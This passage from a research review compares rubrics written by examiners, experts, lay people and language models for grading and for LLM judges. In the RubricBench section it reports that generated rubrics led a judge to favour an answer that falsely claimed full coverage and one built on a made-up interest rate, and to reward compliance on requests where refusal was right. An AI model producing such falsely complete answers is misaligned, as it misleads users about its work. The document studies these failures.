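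Child and colleagues also tested whether a mark scheme's layout matters. They took a GCSE English mark scheme and, without changing the level descriptors, put key terms in bold, moved the guidance next to the levels and fitted the levels onto one page. Seventeen examiners, all trained by the same principal examiner, marked 150 scripts, some with the old layout and some with the new one. The new layout didn't significantly improve reliability on one question but may have helped on the other, partly because examiners used a wider range of marks. Using the same template for all the rubrics in a comparison would rule out layout as a cause of differences between them.

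The effect of adding detail to a mark scheme is less certain. Child and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 27,000 exam questions in which detailed, question-specific descriptors were associated with slightly better reliability, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. Detail helps examiners with answers they would otherwise have to judge unaided, but it also gives them more to remember. According to Ofqual's summary of *Standardisation methods, mark schemes*, a literature review it published, the most consistent advice was to keep mark schemes clear and avoid unnecessary complexity. A language model can reread a long scheme for every answer, so it might gain more from extra detail than a person does, though it would still have to choose between conflicting rules.

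### Can written criteria fix a standard?

Royce Sadler, who studied grading in universities, argued that written criteria can't fix a standard by themselves. A word like "thorough" has meaning only in relation to work the reader has in mind, and defining it takes more words with the same problem. Sue Bloxham and colleagues argued that university lecturers with the same criteria notice different things, interpret the criteria differently, and rely on standards formed over years of reading students' work. These standards are tacit knowledge, which people can use without being able to state it fully.

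Research on examiners supports much of this. Child and colleagues cite a study in which people marking portfolios disagreed about what counted as a "detailed" or "basic" description, and another that suggests markers compare each answer with their own idea of a typical one. Reference answers don't eliminate disagreement. Nagl describes a German law exam in which 15 or 16 graders, who had a model solution but no points scheme, marked each of 15 scripts. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale.

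Exam boards answer Sadler's argument by not relying on words alone. NCFE's *Level 1/2 Technical Award in Graphic Design* (2025), a published mark scheme, directs markers to standardisation materials that the chief examiner has marked. Markers then decide whether a new answer is the same as, better than or worse than the exemplar. Markers who have all seen the same "thorough" answer don't need a perfect definition of the word.

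This reply seems right about consistency. Raikes and colleagues' results suggest that written explanations attached to marked answers can provide much of the benefit of a meeting, at least for factual essays, and anyone who has those explanations can put them in a judge's instructions. But the examiners in Ofqual's *Quality of Marking Qualitative Research Study* (2014) worried that online training gave them too little chance to ask questions and clear up misunderstandings, particularly on papers with extended answers. An exemplar gives the mark for one answer, but examiners still have to work out which features earned it.

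Standardisation doesn't solve the circularity problem either. *Which is better*, a study of experienced and inexperienced markers, points out that monitoring treats senior examiners' marks as correct. One senior examiner's odd preference can therefore spread to a whole team and to any judge that learns from the exemplars.

In *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)*, No More Marking, a company that sells assessment by comparing pairs of scripts, goes further and advises against any prescriptive criteria for extended writing. The company had human and AI judges assess about 4,000 school essays on the Battle of Hastings, then used a model to check the factual claims in a sample of them. Essays with more false statements scored higher on average. The company argues that ambitious students write more and so make more mistakes. One of the highest-scoring essays put the battle in February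 instead of October, and one of the lowest-scoring made almost no factual claims.

This is a good argument against deducting a mark for every factual error. But a criterion could still reward accurate evidence and ignore minor slips, and the specialist's wording for the railways question is closer to that. The wider claim that markers can do without a detailed scheme has some support. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* reports a study in which comparing pairs of answers, putting answers in rank order and marking with a scheme all produced very similar rankings. But a ranking doesn't establish how many marks an answer deserves or give a student reasons for the result.

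### Three levels of judgement

*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the knowledge behind a mark into three levels, which helps show what a rubric can replace. Codified practice is what an authority has written down, such as band descriptors and official definitions of question words like "explain". Marker heuristics are habits learned by marking, such as recognising common misconceptions and knowing how much evidence is enough. Moderation and standard-setting are collective work, in which an institution compares markers and cohorts and adjusts its standards over time. The table applies these levels to the railways question.

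| Level | What an examiner would know | What a written rubric can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Codified practice | Top marks require a "sustained judgement" | The rule, though the judge must still interpret it |
| Marker heuristics | Two sentences weighing the mills against the railways are usually enough, but one in the conclusion isn't | Part of it, as question-specific rules and marked exemplars with reasons |
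| Moderation and standard-setting | The team has been marking this question too severely, and this year's paper was hard | The outcome, such as a correction or a grade boundary, once people have decided it |

Xu and colleagues say their system, which builds rubrics from official documents, mainly covers codified practice, partly covers heuristics, and leaves moderation to people.

Each amendment at standardisation turns a heuristic into a written rule, so the border between the first two levels moves during an exam series. The published scheme for a past paper can therefore contain much more examiner knowledge than the general descriptors for the same qualification. Even the board's specialists don't yet have this knowledge for a new question, because nobody has read any scripts for it. Someone marking a practice question that never appeared in a real exam can't get this knowledge from any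 official document.

### Public and examiner wording in IELTS

IELTS, an English test that universities and immigration authorities use, allows a direct comparison of public and examiner criteria. Before May 2023, its writing examiners had a more detailed, confidential version of the public band descriptors, according to *Changes to the IELTS Writing Assessment Criteria*, an article on the test-preparation site E2Language. That month, IELTS (2023) published the full scales that its examiners use. The test's owners had just revised those scales, so the current public text differs from the old confidential one.

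The table compares excerpts about the essay task from the older public version, the examiners' wording as quoted in IELTS's review of its writing scales (2023), and IELTS's *Writing Band Descriptors* (2023).

| Band and criterion | Older public version | Examiners' version before the revision | Public since May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, response to the question | "fully addresses all parts of the task" | "fully explored"; "nothing can reasonably be added" | "appropriately addressed and explored in depth" |
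| 8, response to the question | "sufficiently addresses all parts of the task" | "appropriately and sufficiently addressed" | Same as the examiners' earlier wording |
| 9, coherence | Cohesion "attracts no attention" | The same, and the reader can follow the message "effortlessly" | The reader can follow the message "effortlessly"; cohesion "very rarely attracts attention" |

The older public version left out some substantive criteria, so a judge using it would not have been prompted to check whether a reader could follow a Band 9 essay without effort. The two versions differ less on how well an essay answers the question, and "appropriately and sufficiently" seems unlikely to settle many cases that "sufficiently" didn't.

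Examiners found the detailed wording difficult as well. In 2019, IELTS surveyed 436 of them, nearly all with more than a year's examining experience. Only 37% felt confident applying Band 9 for response to the question, and 44% applying Band 8, compared with at least 64% for most other bands. Many struggled to distinguish a "fully explored" question from one that the student had "appropriately and sufficiently addressed", and some objected that one can always add something to an essay.

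IELTS then changed the wording and prepared new training. As a check, 100 examiners marked a set of 1,000 responses with the old descriptors and then, after seven weeks and a training exercise, marked them again with the new ones. At least eight examiners marked each response in each round. Where scores changed, they almost always went up, and the analysis suggested that no response would gain more than one point on a criterion. Because the examiners had both new training and new wording, we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, an LLM judge with pre-2023 descriptors might be slightly too severe for the current test, even if it had matched examiners well before.

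The current public document also requires a script to fully fit the positive features of a band, and uses bold type to mark the negative features that limit a rating. This differs from AQA's best-fit rule. A judge given the IELTS bands with a general instruction to choose the best fit could put a script with one missing feature in a higher band than an examiner would. The mistake would be easy to make because the descriptors themselves would be official.

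Some advice to examiners is still not in the descriptors. During the revision, IELTS decided to deal with less critical problems in a separate examiner booklet, where examiners had asked for more guidance on essays that were too short and on typing errors in the computer-based test. The May 2023 announcement covers the band descriptors and the key assessment criteria that support them, but does not mention the booklet or the scripts that examiners train on.

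### How accurate is informal guidance?

Informal guidance can be useful and wrong at the same time, as advice about IELTS shows. E2Language correctly told students that the examiners' descriptors had become public, but added that "All information is public", which overlooks the booklet and the training. *New IELTS Band Descriptors for Writing in 2023?* (2023), from the tutors behind the My IELTS Classroom Podcast, points out that the new text makes the limits on a rating clearer. It also promises that the text will not change how examiners mark, whereas IELTS's own exercise had found small increases.

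Another preparation site, OneIELTS, correctly reports that the four writing criteria have equal weight, but then concludes that one weak criterion "caps the whole skill". According to IDP IELTS, one of the test's owners, the writing score is an average across the criteria and both tasks, rounded to the nearest half band. A student who gets 7, 7, 7 and 5 on both tasks would therefore get 6.5, but a judge that took "caps" literally would give 5. The site may only mean that a weak criterion lowers the average. A student would probably understand that, but a rubric generator might write a rule that limits the score to the lowest criterion.

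These examples show that errors occur, but not how common they are or whether they usually change a score. Tutors' advice probably tends to replace judgements of quality with features that are easy to teach, as the invented tutor did by requiring three dated facts. Tutors may also mistake what successful essays have in common for what earned the marks. For example, if most top essays end with a formal conclusion, a tutor might call one compulsory even though examiners don't require it. Advice probably goes out of date too, because old pages stay online after a board changes its criteria. Tutors seem most likely to leave out unusual but valid answers, since they have less reason to discuss an approach that few students will take.

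These are all hypotheses, and there is reason to expect some informal guidance to be good. Most GCSE and A-level examiners are current or former teachers, so a tutor may also be an examiner. Boards also share some of their training with teachers. AQA's *A-level Science* (2025) update offers teachers free live courses in which a senior examiner leads marking activities and discussion. A tutor who has taken one may know more about applying the mark scheme than a subject expert who has only read it.

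Researchers could test the hypotheses by collecting specific claims from a random sample of preparation sites and asking several senior examiners to check each one against the scheme and their training materials. The researchers could then add each wrong claim separately to an otherwise accurate rubric and measure how much a judge's scores change. A rare false claim about a limit or a required feature could move a student down a whole level, while one that everyone repeats might not affect the marks.

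## How do criteria written by experts, lay people and models differ?

The invented wordings for the railways question are based on the assumption that a specialist, a tutor and a model would notice different things. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking real experts, lay people and models to write criteria for the same tasks. The experts weren't official examiners and the lay people weren't tutors, so the study shows how subject knowledge changes the criteria people write, but not how official criteria differ from informal ones.

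### Three groups and six requests

The experts were five registered dietitians, averaging 12 years' experience, and five school mathematics teachers, averaging eight. Of the ten lay people, five had received professional nutrition advice and five had received tutoring or similar help. Each person wrote criteria for three requests that someone might send to a chatbot. They spent about ten minutes on each, seeing only the request, then about 15 minutes reading three chatbot answers and revising or adding criteria. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote criteria in the same two stages.

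The table paraphrases one criterion from each group for each request.

| Request | Expert | Lay person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this cinnamon cereal a good choice for someone cutting down on sugar? | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% for fibre and for protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugar and its possible effects in detail |
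| What should I eat with Crohn's disease? | Give a daily fluid target in ounces equal to half the person's weight in pounds | Explain what Crohn's disease is and does | Give clear, practical advice suited to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease |
| Which diets would help me lose weight? | Leave out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting | Give examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
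| Can I have a hint for this equation? | Offer other approaches, such as finding a common denominator | Go through the steps from the start and show where the student is | Guide the student without solving the whole problem |
| Is my answer about two cars right? | Tell the student that they divided when they should have subtracted | Point out anything wrong and ask questions to re-teach it | Use proper notation and step-by-step calculations |
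| How does the quadratic formula work? | Include the standard form, *ax*² + *bx* + *c* | Start with a short introduction to quadratic equations | State the formula correctly |

The dietitian's limits for the cereal come from professional knowledge, since the request doesn't mention them. They also leave a judge little to decide. The model's criterion is much looser, so an answer could meet it by discussing sugar at length and still recommend a sugary cereal. The model's criteria for the Crohn's disease request mostly repeated the request itself, including the woman's age. Lay people wanted answers they could use, with plain language, clear headings and foods within their budget.

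But a specific criterion can also be wrong. In the request about cars, two cars set off towards each other from cities 120 miles apart, at 40 and 60 miles per hour, and the student writes 40*t* = 60*t*. The main mistake is the equation, because the two distances should add up to 120. In this criterion, the teacher instead faults the next step and advises subtracting, which would lead the student to conclude that the cars meet after zero hours. The teacher may have dealt with the equation in another criterion, but a judge that applied this one literally would fail a chatbot for explaining only the real mistake. The model's vaguer criterion would not cause this problem.

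Experts also contradicted each other. One mathematics teacher said that an answer about the quadratic formula should not describe what the discriminant (the part under the square root) does, while another wanted the answer to cover its implications. Both positions are reasonable for some students, which is one more reason to include several authors from each source when comparing sources.

### How many criteria did each group write?

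Szymanski and colleagues sorted the criteria into themes. The table shows the average number of criteria each person or model wrote for some of these themes, before and after reading the chatbot's answers.

| Theme | Experts | Lay people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: dietary information | 5.0 → 4.2 | 5.4 → 2.4 | 10.0 → 6.4 |
| Nutrition: safety of the diet | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |
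| Nutrition: follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Nutrition: understandable answer | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Nutrition: visual formatting | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Mathematics: concepts | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0 → 0 | 4.2 → 2.2 |
| Mathematics: visual formatting | 0 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.8 |

Models wrote the longest lists of criteria. Across all themes, each model wrote about 27 nutrition criteria before seeing any answers, compared with 22 for each dietitian and 19 for each lay person. In mathematics, the model wrote 26, the teacher 14 and the lay person 13. The length of a rubric is therefore a poor indicator of how much knowledge went into it.

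Before reading any answers, only the dietitians wanted the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, for example about a person's eating history. No model ever added this as a criterion. Lay people wrote no criteria about whether a diet was safe, even after reading answers that recommended diets a dietitian considered harmful.

Lay people mentioned layout from the start, when no expert did. But after reading real answers, dietitians wrote more than twice as many criteria about understandability as lay people did. This complicates the idea that lay people care about clarity while experts care about content. Experts may care just as much about clarity but take it for granted until they see an unclear answer.

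### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for how people's criteria change as they read the outputs they are judging. It compares this to teachers updating a rubric as they grade and discover common errors. It also warns that switching models can mean rethinking the criteria, since they partly depend on what the old model produced.

In Szymanski and colleagues' study, experts and lay people often changed their criteria in response to faults in the answers. One dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer had suggested them. The models tended to turn whatever was in the answers into a requirement. For example, a model added a criterion about the cereal's high sugar content only after an answer had pointed it out, whereas a dietitian had included the sugar content from the start. As a result, a model's criteria sometimes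 directly contradicted an expert's. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after one step, but the criteria from a model that had processed the answers required a breakdown of the steps that followed.

Szymanski and colleagues report that the three groups' criteria also converged at this stage, because all of them began to reward features they had seen, such as worked examples and bulleted lists. The counts support this for formatting in mathematics but not for understandability in nutrition, where the experts' count rose sharply while the models' fell.

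Drift improves a rubric when an answer exposes a real gap, but if the writer just likes something the answer happened to do, the rubric will penalise good answers that do something else. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write criteria before seeing outputs and, if there is money for it, return later to look for errors and omissions. Exam boards already work in roughly this order, but they use scripts from across the ability range. Three fluent chatbot answers are a much narrower sample, and may all have the same omission.

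The study is small, with 20 people and six requests, and the models date from 2024. The researchers also kept the models' prompts minimal. Interviewers asked people what specific information an answer should include, while the prompt only asked models for one-sentence criteria that a judge could mark true or false. Some of the experts' extra detail may therefore come from the interviewers' question. The researchers didn't test whether any group's criteria led to more accurate scores.

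### How developers collect thousands of expert criteria

Physicians wrote about ten criteria for each of the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, with weights from −10 to 10. In one conversation, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. A response earns 10 points for telling her that staff will arrange an urgent transfer, and 7 for advising her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord slips out first. It loses 10 points for recommending manoeuvres that someone in labour can't perform on herself.

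Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe the writing process for a benchmark in law and finance in more detail. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. The process had five steps:

1. An expert writes a question based on real work, sometimes through a conversation with a model.
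2. The expert writes 10 to 30 criteria. Each should be correct, cover one thing, not overlap with the others, and contain everything a judge needs to apply it.
3. For each criterion, the expert picks one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level.
4. A second expert edits the work, and software checks that the criteria follow the rules.
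5. An independent expert marks each final criterion "agree" or "disagree".

At the last step, the independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This suggests that few criteria are outright wrong, but it doesn't show that another expert would have written a similar rubric, because it's easier to approve a sensible criterion than to think of it. The criteria also don't always follow the rules. One finance criterion, worth 10 points, requires an answer to state all four steps of a plan, so an answer that states three gets none of the points.

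Experts agree less when they apply the criteria. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade two models' answers to 101 of the tasks, and the experts' Cohen's kappa was 0.59. Like QWK, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, but it treats every disagreement equally.

Physicians seem to agree even less on HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether answers met a criterion. Nearly every case had two physicians, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Much of the agreement in the other 77.5% could be due to chance, because the physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree in about 65% of cases. By that rough calculation, kappa is only about 0.37. The two benchmarks use different answers and criteria, so the gap doesn't show that lawyers write clearer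 rubrics than doctors.

Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Almost all the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. They disagreed in 13% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, and in 13% where there was no uncertainty. An author who wants markers to agree might therefore do better to clarify an unclear question than to keep refining the rubric.

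However, these judgments cover only 34 general criteria that HealthBench reuses across many conversations. Physicians might agree more about a concrete criterion, such as one about raising the hips.

### Do generated criteria match the physicians'?

HealthBench gives researchers a large set of expert criteria to compare with generated ones. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to write rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations. Given only the conversation, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. When the researchers also gave it physicians' rubrics for similar conversations, the figures fell to 41% and 42%, though the model repeated itself more.

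Dhole and Agichtein call the unmatched criteria "hallucinations", which seems too strong, because a criterion can be valid even if no physician thought of it. The figures also depend heavily on what counts as a match. With a looser similarity threshold, the share of unmatched criteria drops from 56% to 9%.

The example about labour is easier to interpret. The model included the woman's possible need for an urgent transfer and listed heavy bleeding as a warning sign, but it left out raising the hips and what to do for bleeding while waiting for transport. Szymanski and colleagues found the same difference between models and dietitians.

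The model's rubric also contains a sign error that someone without medical training could find and fix. It gives −5 points to the criterion "avoids suggesting any home management" of complications without professional care, and −4 to "does not downplay the urgency", so an answer loses points for being safe. The rubric's positive points total 17 and its negative points total −17, so an answer that did everything the rubric was meant to reward would score zero. If this happened often, it would help explain why physicians' own answers averaged −0.04 on the models' rubrics and 0.37 on the physicians' rubrics.

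Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of that kind, but their criteria still differ from the experts'. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics from Opus 5 and two open models on 105 HealthBench conversations. Because comparing the wording of criteria can mislead, they had a model edit each answer until it met every generated criterion, then checked how many more of the physicians' criteria it met. Answers edited to fit Opus 5's rubrics met 11% of the physicians' criteria that they had previously failed. The other two models' rubrics produced no clear gain.

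The results were very different when the edits made answers worse. Answers that failed every generated criterion also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. So models and physicians seem to agree on much of what makes an answer bad, but not on what a decent answer still lacks. This contrast is partly unsurprising, since a deliberately worsened answer will do badly on almost any rubric.

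The physicians' rubrics and the generated ones each contain criteria that the other lacks. Editing answers to meet the physicians' criteria barely improved their scores on the generated rubrics. If the generated rubrics were just thinner versions of the physicians', answers that met all the physicians' criteria should have met nearly all the generated ones too. The experiment can't show whose extra criteria are better. Skalnes and colleagues also found more overlap between criteria within the physicians' rubrics than within any model's.

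### Are models consistent with their own criteria?

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) used a framework called GER-Eval to test whether models apply their own criteria more reliably than someone else's. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote rubrics for chatbot dialogue, instruction following, news summaries and biomedical summaries. They typically produced five to seven broad criteria, such as coherence and relevance, many of which matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks.

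Each model then scored texts twice with its own rubric, once with scored examples in the prompt and once without. Averaged over the five models and four tasks, the two scores matched 69% of the time, compared with 71% for the human rubric. These figures don't support Siro and colleagues' conclusion that models interpret their own criteria better than human ones.

A bigger problem appeared when Siro and colleagues gave one model's rubric to the others and measured how well the models agreed, using a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On dialogue, the models agreed well when they used Llama's rubric, with coefficients from 0.73 to 0.81. On biomedical summaries, no criterion in Llama's or GPT-4o's rubric reached 0.2, and the coefficient for Llama's accuracy criterion was only 0.07. If the summaries were similar in quality, that alone would lower the coefficients, just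 as QWK falls when scripts vary little. But the result fits the cereal example, since a general request for accuracy leaves each judge to supply the facts, and different models may supply different ones. The test used rubrics from only two models, so it doesn't show whether an expert's list of required facts would have solved the problem.

### What do lay criteria tell us about tutors' advice?

The lay people in Szymanski and colleagues' study probably resemble only one kind of writer of informal guidance, the student who posts tips on a forum without ever having marked anything. If so, these students will write mostly about layout and clear explanation, and may leave out things that only someone with training would check, as the lay people left out the safety of a diet.

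The lay people's criteria are a poor guide to what tutors would write. The lay people described what they wanted from an answer as clients or learners, whereas a tutor tries to predict what an examiner will reward. They also had only ten minutes and no documents. A tutor may have years of students' results and a folder of past mark schemes, and even a successful candidate has seen at least one official mark. The mathematics teachers in the study are arguably closer to tutors than the lay people, since tutors and examiners often come from the same profession. If so, the gap between an exam board's criteria and a good tutor's could be much smaller than the gap between a dietitian's and a client's.

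The lay people's criteria also cannot show how often tutors replace a standard with an easy rule such as "include three dated facts", because nobody in the study was trying to help a student pass an exam.

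## Do judges decide better with human-written rubrics than with generated ones?

Experts, lay people and models write different criteria, but the differences only matter if they change what a judge decides. Several studies compare the same judge's decisions with human-written and generated rubrics. In most, the judge chooses the better of two chatbot answers, which is simpler than giving a mark, and none uses an examining board's rubric.

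### One judge, three conditions

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Its benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and everyday matters, and records which answer people preferred. Each judge chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with a human-written one. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with people. Guessing would score about 50%.

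| Judge | Human rubric | Own rubric | Human minus own (points) | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 27.1 | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 56.9 |

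The 27% gap that Zhang and colleagues describe is in percentage points. DeepSeek's improvement from 57.8% to 84.9% is 47% in relative terms. The gap averages 26.4 points across the seven judges.

Nine annotators wrote the human rubrics. They were practitioners in the relevant fields and PhD candidates in computer science or related subjects, not examining-board specialists. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each request without seeing any answers, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Most of the rubrics had four to six items. The models also worked from the request alone, so the human and generated rubrics were based on the same material. However, the human rubrics had a second author and a reviewer, and Zhang and colleagues spot-checked some of them against other models' answers.

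On a random sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's accuracy as a judge fell from 83% to 54%. Because people showed a similar drop, the judge's ability to apply criteria can't explain most of the gap.

Some of the remaining errors occur because the judge doesn't follow the human rubric. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

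### What did the generated rubrics miss?

One user asked for Java code to convert queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to say so and to state which queries its code covered. The model's rubric was based on a literal reading of the request and required particular programming tools. With that rubric, the judge rejected an honest partial solution and accepted one that falsely claimed to cover everything.

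Another user asked how much 120,000 would grow to in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric gave credit for asking for the rate. The model-generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that used a made-up rate of 3%. Both cases resemble the railways question, where a student can write an excellent essay by rejecting the premise.

The gap was smallest where requests spelled out their requirements. On pairs that tested instruction following, Gemini 3 Flash scored 74% with its own rubrics and 86% with human ones. On coding it scored 59% and 88%, and on safety 25% and 91%. In safety cases, the right answer was often a refusal, but the model's rubrics tended to reward doing what the user asked. Only 7% of the pairs were about safety, so they account for about 5 of the 27 points in Gemini's overall gap.

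Extra computation didn't make judges more accurate with generated rubrics. When Zhang and colleagues had models sample 32 rubrics instead of 4, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics made almost no difference. By contrast, Gemini scored 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight.

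### Rubric recall and hallucination rate

Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely generated rubrics matched the human ones:

rubric recall = human criteria with a generated match ÷ all human criteria

hallucination rate = generated criteria with no human match ÷ all generated criteria

If a human rubric has five criteria and a model's has eight, and three of the model's criteria match two of the human ones, then recall, the share of human criteria matched, is 2/5, or 40%. The hallucination rate, the share of the model's criteria that match no human one, is 5/8, or 62.5%.

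Five automatic methods had recalls of 26% to 54% and hallucination rates of 54% to 76%. CheckEval, which had the highest recall, started from general criteria that people had written. RocketEval, which had the lowest hallucination rate, generated only about four criteria per request and missed nearly two-thirds of the human-written criteria.

These figures depend on a strict definition of a match, under which two criteria must accept and reject essentially the same answers. In the invented railways example, the model's checklist might not match any of the specialist's criteria, because "relevant historical evidence" is looser than "specific evidence". A language model did the matching, and people agreed with 79% of a sample of its decisions. "Hallucination" is too strong a word for an unmatched criterion, as it is with the HealthBench figures from Dhole and Agichtein.

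A judge doesn't always decide better when its generated criteria match human ones more closely. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) reports that one method matched RubricBench's human criteria less closely than simple prompting did, but led to more accurate choices. A criterion can distinguish good answers from bad ones even if the human author left it out.

### Would the gap be as large on ordinary answers?

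The answer is probably no, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs. From existing collections of human preferences, they kept pairs that met at least one of three conditions: the request had several requirements, some unstated; the worse answer looked better, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long; or other models made at least two reasoning errors when judging the pair. A generic rubric that rewards thoroughness and clear presentation will often favour the worse answer in such pairs. This selection also explains how judges without a rubric could do worse than guessing.

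The best automatic method in *From Cases to Criteria*, which adapts human rubrics from earlier questions, was 21.8 points behind human rubrics on RubricBench but only 4.1 points behind on HealthBench. The selection of pairs may explain only part of this difference, because the benchmarks differ in subject and in their human rubrics as well as in difficulty.

The gap on RubricBench seems real. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Support Vector Rubrics* with GPT-OSS-120B and their own prompts, and the judge scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human ones. It's less clear whether judges' own rubrics are better than no rubric. They helped all seven of Zhang and colleagues' judges, but only three of the seven that Sun and colleagues tested. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% in Zhang and colleagues' study and 56.1% in Sun and colleagues', so the baseline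 depends heavily on the prompt.

Sun and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, which scored 60.3% with its own rubrics, hardly better than the older judges. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which these studies did not test.

### Can a generated rubric be worse than none?

Generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another test of judges, from 55.6% to 42.9% in a Meta study, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues repeat this result in their survey. Shen and colleagues used 350 pairs of GPT-4o's answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote a rubric from the question alone, then used it to choose between the answers. Shen and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1-405B and used a second benchmark, PPE, made up of people's preferences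 between chatbot answers.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

So a poor rubric can be worse than none, and the harm appeared with more than one model and on more than one benchmark. But Shen and colleagues didn't test human-written rubrics, so this isn't evidence that people would have written better ones.

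The table also suggests that the material a rubric writer works from matters, as well as who the writer is. GPT-4o's rubrics improved by 24 points on JudgeBench when the model saw eight sample answers first. Shen and colleagues' method also splits any criterion that more than two of the samples meet into narrower ones. It then removes duplicates and criteria that favour a weak model's answers over GPT-4o's, and gives overlapping criteria less weight.

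Much of the improvement seems to depend on which model wrote the samples. Half came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o, and when all of them came from GPT-4o, the full method scored 62.3% instead of 73.3%. On questions with a right answer, Gemini's attempts may have shown GPT-4o what to look for, as a reference answer would. When Sun and colleagues ran the method on RubricBench, it scored 57.6%, slightly below what the judge scored with its own rubrics.

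### What happens when a model rewrites human criteria?

A board or teacher might prefer to write a short rubric and have a model expand it. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on criteria for research reports written by AI systems. Its benchmark has 101 requests and 2,593 criteria. The people who wrote the criteria had strong backgrounds in science or technology and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in every topic.

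Nine annotators graded 303 reports, and Sharma and colleagues measured how well a judge's verdicts matched theirs. They used macro F1, where 1 is a perfect score. It averages the judge's performance over the possible verdicts, so a judge can't do well by always giving the most common one.

Adding short examples to the criteria, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, improved agreement by 1.2 to 2.8 points (hundredths of the F1 scale) when the judge could only answer "met" or "unmet", and by 2.5 to 3.6 points when it could also give partial credit. Rao and Callison-Burch found a gain of similar size from showing a judge answers that had already been marked.

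Sharma and colleagues then had a model rewrite the criteria, adding its own qualifications and examples. Agreement fell by 15 to 22 points, depending on the reports and the scale. For reports by Google's research tool, for instance, it fell from 0.76 to 0.56.

This is good evidence against letting a model elaborate a finished rubric without checking the result, but weaker evidence about rubrics that a model writes from scratch. If the annotators graded with the original wording, as seems likely, the drop shows that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant, not necessarily that it made them worse. Sharma and colleagues also didn't have a person expand the criteria to the same length, so some of the drop might come from length or rewording rather than from the model. Any change in meaning is still a problem for someone trying to reproduce an examiner's marks. An examining board that has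 agreed what "sustained judgement" means wouldn't want a judge to work from a model's elaboration of it.

### Learning criteria from people's choices

Sun and colleagues argue that generated rubrics fail because models describe good answers in general instead of identifying what separates two close ones. Their system, Support Vector Rubrics, learns criteria from 36,591 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. It works in four steps:

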